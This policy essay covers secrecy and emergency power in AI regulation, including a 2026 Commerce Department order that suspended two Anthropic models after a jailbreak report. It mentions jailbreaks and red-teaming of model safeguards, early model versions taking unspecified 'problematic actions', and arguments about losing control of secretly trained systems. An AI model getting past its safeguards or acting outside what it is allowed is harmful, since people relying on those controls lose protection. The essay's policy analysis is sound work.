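In 1998, Congress granted a narrow antitrust exemption that let companies cooperate on fixing the Year 2000 bug, a flaw that made older software misread dates after 1999. The exemption ended in July 2001 and did not cover agreements to fix prices or output, divide markets or boycott anyone. A similar law could protect conversations about AI safety, but not a joint limit on the pace of AI development, because a court could well regard that as an agreement on output.

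Congress would have to pass a broader exemption to allow a joint limit, and it could use the same time to write the limit itself. A company that says there is no time for legislation therefore has a weak case for a statutory exemption, which is also legislation. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for a law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he accepted much of the race argument while asking for more rules.

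## Secrecy about AI systems and decisions

A company that wants to avoid a rule, or an official who wants to impose one very quickly, often has evidence that nobody else can see. There may be a good reason to hide some of it. But "the details are secret" can refer to four different things, and a reason for hiding one of them seldom justifies hiding the others.

### Four things to hide

In the Friday evening case, two testers reported that a new model had helped them break into a replica of a hospital's network. Suppose a second laboratory confirms the result, and the agency orders the model taken offline.

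| What the agency could hide | In the hospital case | Best reason to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical detail | The commands that got the testers in | Attackers could copy them before hospitals repair their systems. |
| The existence or ability of a model | The fact that this model can break into such networks | Thieves would know which model to steal. |
| The evidence for the decision | How often the attack worked, and how much the model contributed | Some results would give away the method. |
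| The rule behind the decision | The statute, and the level of danger that triggers an order | Developers might aim to stay just below the trigger. |

Hiding the commands protects hospitals while they make repairs. That doesn't justify hiding that the attack worked in 3 of 40 attempts, since that figure would hardly help an attacker but would help everyone else judge the order. Nor does it justify hiding the name of the statute, which would help an attacker even less.

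The usual arguments for secrecy support hiding different things. Fear of misuse is a reason to withhold working attacks. Fear of theft is a reason to guard a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run it) and perhaps the methods that produced them. Fear of premature alarm can justify briefly withholding news of an unconfirmed ability. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen imagines health officials who discover a new virus and don't yet know how it spreads. Saying nothing might prevent a panic, but it would also stop people from taking precautions.

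Outsiders can't correct mistakes in secret evidence or check whether the danger is as great as the claimant says. The claimant also usually gains from being believed. An agency gets more power, and a company gets a reputation for having the strongest model. Secret evidence therefore deserves less weight than the same evidence would if it were public, unless someone independent has examined it.

Secret rules are the hardest to defend. The Brennan Center's *The New Era of Secret Law* begins with a Justice Department memo that stayed secret until 2004. The memo concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected members of al-Qaeda or the Taliban. The government could have published that conclusion without naming any prisoners. *Secret Law* (2018) proposes, among other reforms, that the scope of secret law should not itself be secret, so that people would at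 least know which subjects the hidden rules cover.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen calls a state secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly estimate what it is. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, which leaves outsiders no chance to challenge it. Most secrets fall in between. Their depth depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. For example, a dozen intelligence officers might all support a plot to assassinate a foreign leader, but a few Justice Department lawyers could stop it if they were told.

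If a company announces that it is withholding a model because the model is too good at hacking, legislators can ask to see the tests and hospitals can ask for help. They would not know to ask if the company said nothing. Secrecy also limits freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, because whoever files them must already know roughly what to look for.

Pozen accepts that deep secrets are sometimes useful, since even a hint can ruin some plans. He finds them less objectionable when officials have clear authority, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, would cause severe harm by disclosing the secret, and admit what they did as soon as they can. Shallow secrets can also be harmful. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon examines shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct, where people may know that a programme exists but be unable to find out that it breaks the law.

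Pozen was writing about governments, which act in their citizens' name. A private company doesn't owe the public an account of every product in development. It owes more if its secret model could harm people outside the company, or if it cites the secret as a reason it should be exempt from a rule.

### The atomic bomb

The best historical case for hiding technical detail comes from 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, when American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission. As Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, one of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Germany's bomb project had other problems, so nobody can say how much withholding this paper mattered. But the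 withholding was voluntary and did little harm, and the plan was to publish the papers later under their original dates so that the physicists would get credit.

The Manhattan Project hid far more. Harry Truman learned about it in full only after he became president in April 1945. By then, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing its secrets to the Soviet Union for years. Each worker was supposed to learn only what the job required. Quist reports that this policy significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

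Pozen uses the atomic bomb to show that a secret's depth depends on how people describe it. Everyone expected the government to develop weapons during a war, but hardly anyone could have anticipated an atomic bomb. A company can exploit the same ambiguity by saying that its unreleased models aren't secret because everyone assumes they exist.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 carried wartime secrecy into peacetime. An early draft restricted only technical information and left basic science free, but Congress found it hard to separate the two. The final Act covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing nuclear fuel and using it for power. Such data were "born secret": the law restricted them from the moment they existed, without any official deciding they were dangerous. Even private citizens could be forbidden to share their own ideas.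 The government used this power as recently as 2001, on a privately developed method of separating isotopes with lasers.

The born-secret rule is based on the premises of novelty and time. Its rationale is that a discovery might be so important that the country could not wait for an official to assess it. But the restriction has no end date, so it continues long after an official could have assessed the discovery.

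### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government sued to stop publication, and its lawyers argued in a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal that even Morland's original work was "classified at birth".

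In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He relied on the "disparity of risk" between wrongly blocking the article, which would seriously infringe press freedom, and wrongly allowing it, which could open the way to nuclear annihilation. He also saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

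Warren was right about the technical details, and his point also applies to officials, who can withhold a design and still explain their policy. His comparison of risks is weaker. An injunction prevents only the harm that publication would add. If foreign governments could already find the information, that harm was close to zero, no matter how destructive the bomb was. The case therefore depended on whether the information was still secret, and the government held some of the best evidence on that.

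In November 1977 a classification officer at the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote to the Department of Energy about radiation implosion, the use of X-rays to compress the bomb's fuel. He reported that German scientists understood the idea and that Japanese and Canadian scientists probably did too. His letter was classified. In *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (2002), Morland describes how Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, tried to get it to Hans Bethe, the physicist whose affidavit had impressed Warren. Officials failed to pass it on before Bethe replied. Bethe maintained that Morland's article went far beyond anything already in print. He had a point, since a clear explanation is more useful than scattered clues. But Warren had rejected an expert panel because he thought it would only produce more opinions, and a panel with access to government files might have found the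 letter.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at the Argonne laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he refused in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then described the bomb in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper in Madison published it on September 16. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine counted more than twenty-five publications and broadcasts that had already stated parts of the secret.

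The government first protected a technical detail, then hid evidence against its own claim, and the judge withheld his reasons from the people he had ruled against. Still, closed hearings have some justification. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* quotes government lawyers who said that some of their secret filings were more sensitive than the article itself. That may well have been true, because an expert may have to describe how a design works to show why it is dangerous.

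### How AI differs from the bomb

The risk of theft is a stronger reason for keeping model weights secret than it was for hydrogen bomb designs. A spy who steals a bomb design still needs nuclear fuel and a large industry, while a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough suitable chips to run it. But a company can guard its weights without hiding that the model exists.

Training methods are more like the secret of the hydrogen bomb, because capable people can rediscover them. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of a history by Alex Wellerstein, describes how unstable the boundary between safe and dangerous nuclear knowledge was. That boundary may be even harder to draw in AI, because attackers and the people repairing software use the same skill to find flaws. A born-secret rule for "all data concerning advanced AI" would cover university courses, freely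 available code and the daily work of programmers in many countries. It would also face the free-speech objection that defeated the encryption controls in court.

The government ran the Manhattan Project and could keep its product off the market, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them. A company has commercial reasons both to hide and to exaggerate its capabilities, and freedom-of-information laws don't apply to it. Nuclear secrecy had begun to conflict with private business by the 1960s. Quist reports that the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and they complied. Getting an AI company to give up its main product would be much harder.

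### A secret national project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in a secure facility. He argued that private laboratories could not protect their work from Chinese spies, and that such a powerful technology needed a government chain of command. Later that year, a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. It asked for funding and long-term contracts but did not call for secrecy.

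Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He wrote that with fewer outside experts looking for mistakes, developers would be more likely to lose control of the system, and that the few people in charge could gain enormous, unchecked power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals might sabotage such a project rather than wait for it to succeed. It would also be hard to hide, because satellites can see large data centres and the power plants that supply them.

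Aschenbrenner's worry about spies is serious, but it justifies guarding only weights and methods, whether in a company or a government laboratory. The project's existence, budget and legal limits could still be public. A wholly secret project would also fare badly under Pozen's criteria, since it might last for years and its aim would be broad and controversial.

### Models that companies withhold

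In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built their own version. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and they could say so because the company had announced the model and given its reasons for withholding it.

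Anthropic had much firmer evidence when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among those that would get access first, so they could look for weaknesses in their own products. The software developer Simon Willison agreed with the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

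The restriction was well aimed. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but described its abilities at length, and outsiders could check many of the company's claims later, as software makers fixed the flaws and disclosed them. But Anthropic said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so no published rule determined who would get access or when the restriction would end. Anthropic used its own discretion, and its decision gave some of the world's largest technology companies a head start over smaller ones.

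Anthropic was less open before the announcement on April 7. Its employees had been using an early version of the model widely since February 24, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's systems. The public learned of the model only through an accidental leak on March 26, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), so for about a month it was a deep secret to most people. Anthropic later disclosed that early versions had taken some "problematic actions" and that it had found problems in its safety processes after using the model internally. Outsiders might have asked for a longer review, but they did not know about the model before the leak.

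Companies also use their strongest models to write code and do research long before they sell them, if they ever do. When Kaplan published results for three unreleased Anthropic models in December, those models became less secret, but Anthropic chose what to show and when.

### What the disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a report on it. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use needs no public report. Instead, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic used Mythos for six weeks before announcing it, a period that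 could fall entirely between two summaries.

Developers in California may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify removing it. They must also keep the full text for five years. This is sensible because readers can see that something is missing and an investigator can ask for it later.

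New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. They must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send its AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market. Most of this information goes to officials in confidence. The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market, but it is debatable whether that exclusion covers a model that employees use every day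 for other work.

These laws require more disclosure about companies than about governments. None of them requires officials to publish the evidence for an order against a model, and the Commerce Department gave no public explanation for its June 2026 letter.

### Checking a secret claim

An independent inspector can read the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the evidence. The National Research Council's committee did this for encryption policy, and METR did it at Anthropic. Government laboratories can also test models in classified conditions, but they are poorly placed to check the government's own claims. The party making the claim should not be the only one choosing the inspector, and the inspector should be free to disagree in public and to list whatever that party refused to provide. METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions, so readers can take them into account.

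Pozen thinks that diversity among the people who share a secret matters more than their number. Under American law, the president may in "extraordinary circumstances" tell only eight members of Congress about a covert action, but they are the leaders of both parties in each house and on the two intelligence committees. A similar group could receive the evidence for an emergency order against an AI model, ideally before the order takes effect, while the group can still change the order.

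Courts can examine secret evidence in private, but a judge who hears only the government may miss what an opponent would notice. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews American surveillance requests in secret, has approved nearly all of them. Critics call it a rubber stamp, though the approval rate alone can't prove this because officials may submit only strong requests. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue for privacy and civil liberties in important cases. In the *Progressive* case, a lawyer in that position could have asked the Department of Energy for everything it had written about foreign knowledge of radiation implosion.

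The simplest remedy is to publish later, on a date set in advance. For a software flaw, that could be a fixed number of days after the maker learns of it, which allows time for a repair and gives the maker a reason not to delay. A company can also prove that it has not rewritten its evidence before then. It runs the test report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string at once. When the company releases the report, anyone can run the same function on it and compare the strings, which will not match if even one word has changed. Matching strings don't prove that the tests were honest, or that the company has no other report with a different result.

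## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a government licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. His department published neither the letter nor the evidence behind it. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick relied on export control law, whereas the official in the imaginary Friday case would have had to break a statute to do this. Lawyers still disagree about whether export control law covers such an order.

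### A voluntary scheme and a new model

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order stated explicitly that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing of new models. It also left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and Lutnick used one of those powers.

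The administration had only just settled on this light approach. Trump refused to sign an earlier version on May 21 because the United States was ahead of China and he did not want anything "to get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that he had scrapped a planned 90-day review period. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves American medicines, according to Tech Policy Press.

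On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, private firms, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours trying to get around those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

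A researcher at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm.

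The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes, quotes its main demand, that "until further notice" Anthropic apply for an individual licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Both reports can be right, because the risk Lutnick named is the legal test for sending such a letter, and he gave no facts to show that these models met it.

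### Eighteen days

The shutdown affected many people who were not suspected of anything. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models it had been testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees.

On June 14, more than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions and to assess AI risks openly in future. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, they accepted that AI had made software flaws much easier to find and exploit. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he argued that defenders were racing to fix flaws that Chinese hackers were already stockpiling, and called it "absolutely foolish" to shut down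 the best American tools. The administration had made much the same argument in May against a longer review period.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. They asked which legal powers he had used, what the technical tests had found, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back online and who would decide. They requested answers by June 26.

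On that day Lutnick eased the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, in which he cited "significant progress" in talks. He let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. Neither he nor Anthropic made clear how they had resolved the original concern.

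Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced it would begin restoring access the next day.

In the meantime, one customer, a Californian company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, had sued the government on June 23. Legion, whose developers included Canadians working from Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because AI was advancing so fast that the company could never recover the lost ground. Legion was using the speed of AI as an argument against emergency action. It dropped the suit after access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said that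 every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but a letter that creates a new licence requirement does not need their formal approval.

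### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permanently replaced the lapsed statute, lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this mainly by publishing a list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of advanced AI models to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, so Lutnick needed another way to restrict the models.

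Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence, takes effect at once and requires no rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, Lutnick did not have to claim good cause for skipping public comment, as the agency head in the first example would have done.

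Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two powers that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, which covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to the essay, it is odd that he used a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner. A defender could answer that spies can hide their location and identity. That is a fair reason to worry about access from anywhere, but a poor reason to bar a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff.

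The other power, in 50 USC 4817, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The statute lists notifying an individual company as an example of such a control, which helps the government. But the power applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process that involves several agencies and public comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the process the law required or had claimed authority to bypass it. If officials had not identified these models through that process, section 4817 gives the letter little support.

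The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, a company that lets an Indian engineer in San Francisco read controlled source code exports it to India under this rule. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

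The hardest question is whether someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has received any technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control.

| What Commerce controls | Whom this affects | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly foreign employees who handle them | Well. The weights are the technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. |
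| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with an attack | Arguably. An answer may contain information needed to develop a controlled item. |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Doubtfully. Export controls have not traditionally covered software that people use remotely. |

Lutnick's letter named the models and did not single out any kind of answer, so the government has to defend the broadest version of its claim to justify cutting off ordinary users. Its best argument is distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability from enough answers, then selling access looks a lot like handing over the technology.

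The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this "a considerable stretch". The bureau itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Extracting a model's abilities from its answers is similar work.

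Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The vote suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover remote use, although legislatures also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law. He still finds the legal basis for the letter plausible on its face, and more plausible than the basis for the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

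The narrower reading of "export" seems better when applied to ordinary users, who never see any part of the model. The government's case is strongest for employees with access to the weights, but Rozenshtein observes that barring those employees could exclude the people needed to repair the flaw.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have been no easier to use. Some sanctions under it already cover cloud services, but Congress has barred presidents from using it against "informational materials", and Legion argued that this exemption protected Fable 5.

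### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks gave the government's account on June 13. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amodei refused when officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable and thought the company had put its product ahead of safety.

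Anthropic described a narrow flaw. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic added that no developer could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore stop almost all new releases.

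The comparison with other models addresses only part of the government's concern. Even if the technique had unlocked nothing dangerous, the main question was how much more it could have unlocked. Anthropic said very little, but it was judging its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. The security experts who signed the open letter had less at stake. They also named more models with the same ability, including Kimi 2.7 from China, which an American order to Anthropic could not restrict.

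The accounts conflict most directly over what happened before 5:21 p.m. In its statement, Anthropic mentioned verbal evidence from the government and called the order a "misunderstanding", but did not mention a request to withdraw the model. If officials made that request and Amodei refused, the letter looks much more like a last resort. Dated messages between them would probably show whether this happened. The House members asked when and how the government had first raised its concern.

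Anthropic could not easily argue that the danger was imaginary, because it had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. Its position was still consistent, because it had called the model dangerous without safeguards and released the public version with them. Days before the letter, Amodei had also asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. On June 12, Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have such a power, provided that officials used it through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

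Neither account explains why the letter covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards doesn't make Mythos 5 more dangerous, because Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and only vetted partners can use it. Tom's Hardware also mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to one of the company's models. If such access was part of the reason for the letter, Lutnick had a separate reason to restrict Mythos 5, which he could have given without revealing anything about the jailbreak.

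### Testing the letter against the five premises

The record partly supports the claim that the situation was new. Anthropic, its critics in government and the security experts all agreed that the newest models had changed how easily people could find and exploit software flaws. But Trump had signed an order about such models ten days earlier, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and had chosen voluntary testing. The only new fact after June 9 was the jailbreak, and Anthropic had said at the release that people would find some jailbreaks. Officials needed to show that this one was much worse than those they should have expected when they wrote the earlier order.

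Whether this is a case of misfit depends on how much Fable 5, had it stayed online, would have added to the harm attackers could already do with other models. As in the *Progressive* case, a frightening technology does not justify a restriction that keeps little out of an enemy's hands. The public evidence points against the government, since officials left rival models with similar abilities on sale. But most of that evidence comes from people who wanted the models back, and the government's tests remain secret, so nobody outside the government can settle the question.

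The letter was also poorly matched to the danger. R Street notes that an American could lawfully have asked Fable 5 questions and sent the answers abroad. An American criminal would not have needed a licence. The order stopped these people only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

Lack of time is the government's strongest argument if the flaw was as serious as Sacks claimed. Hundreds of millions of people could already use Fable 5, so officials could not have spent two months collecting comments. That urgency would justify the first few days of the order. It does not explain why Lutnick sent Anthropic no details when he could have done so confidentially that night, or why he had still given the public no reasons when he eased the order two weeks later. Kessler defended the lack of an interagency review by saying that the law did not require one, not that there had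 been no time for it.

Outsiders can only partly judge the government's competence. Kessler told the committee that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, but nobody has published that evaluation. He said his bureau left such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, which at least has technical staff. If the government did test Fable 5 and approve it, its experts either missed a serious flaw or later overruled themselves over a minor one. Missing a flaw would not prove them incompetent, since Anthropic and everyone else who tested the model had missed it too. It was a clearer mistake to bar Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model they might have been repairing, and Lutnick took two weeks to correct it.

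Lutnick's letter lacked the limits expected of an exceptional measure. He set no end date, no review and no test that Anthropic could meet to have the order lifted. Emergency suspensions under the July FRONTIER Act would lapse unless officials renewed them, whereas his order would have continued until he chose to lift it. It lasted 18 days. Both sides had strong reasons to settle, including the damage a long ban could do to confidence in American AI, but the next company may have less bargaining power than Anthropic, which investors had valued at more than $900 billion.

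Representative Ami Bera later asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary testing scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not. A developer that volunteers after hearing this is acting partly under threat. R Street went further and called the June 12 letter the mandatory approval regime that Trump's order had disclaimed. That overstates the law, because Trump's order left existing export powers alone, but it describes a cautious developer's position quite well.

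Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, though he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". By early December, no binding federal rule appears to have followed. The September accord between the White House and AI companies is voluntary, and Congress had passed none of the three serious frontier bills. The Commerce Department can still send another developer the same kind of letter, and there is no published standard for what would prompt one.

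## How courts test a claim of urgency

No judge ruled on the June letter, but two federal courts ruled on an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration and reached opposite conclusions within a month. Both had to decide what a government must show when it says it could not wait. Judges have dealt with that question for decades, and many of their methods require little knowledge of the danger itself.

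### Derogation from human rights treaties

Human rights treaties contain the most explicit tests. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, a government may derogate from (set aside) its duties only in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" and that it has officially proclaimed. Its measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The government must tell the other parties which provisions it has set aside and why, and it may never set aside certain provisions, including the bans on torture and slavery. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets similar limits, and people can bring claims under the Convention to the European Court of Human Rights.

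In 1984 legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to work out what Article 4 means in practice. Their Siracusa Principles are not binding but are much more specific than the treaty. An emergency must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not count. Governments must direct each measure at an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and "an apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. A derogation is not strictly required if ordinary powers would deal with the threat, and the government's own judgment on that point is not conclusive.

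Few of the claims people make about AI would pass this test. A company that may lose customers to a foreign rival faces only an economic difficulty, and an intelligence explosion that might begin in five years is only a potential danger. If attackers had already used a public model to break into hospitals across the country, that might qualify. The principles restrict only departures from basic rights, so a legislature can still regulate a potential danger by ordinary law. This addresses the objection that, if an AI catastrophe were sudden, it would be too late to act once the danger was clear and present.

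### The Belmarsh case

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the British Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. The government derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights to make this possible. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled eight to one in *A and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* that the detention power was incompatible with the Convention.

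Only Lord Hoffmann rejected the government's claim that an emergency threatened the life of the nation. Most of the others accepted it, some with doubts, because they considered the question largely a political judgment. They still ruled against the government because the detention power did not fit the emergency the government had described.

The government accepted that some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, yet it could detain only foreigners. A detainee could end his detention by leaving for any country that would take him. Lord Bingham found this hard to reconcile with a belief that the men were dangerous, since a terrorist could continue his plans from a country as close as France. One detainee was living at home on bail, with an electronic tag and several compulsory phone calls a day. Lord Bingham could not see why such conditions would fail for the others.

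Lord Bingham did not need secret intelligence to make these points. But the ruling did not free anyone, because British courts can declare a statute incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike it down. In 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and applied to citizens as well as foreigners. This shows that a government can respond to a complaint about unequal treatment by restricting more people.

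### Youngstown and the will of Congress

American judges do not apply the covenant directly, because the United States declared when ratifying it that its main provisions would need legislation to take effect in court. Their leading case on emergency power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three.

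Justice Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence than the Court's own. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- With authorisation from Congress, the president's power is at its greatest.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend on events.
- Against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb".

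Jackson put the seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes and, in 1947, had considered and rejected a power to seize plants. He could decide this from statutes and debates, without estimating how many shells the army would lack if the mills closed.

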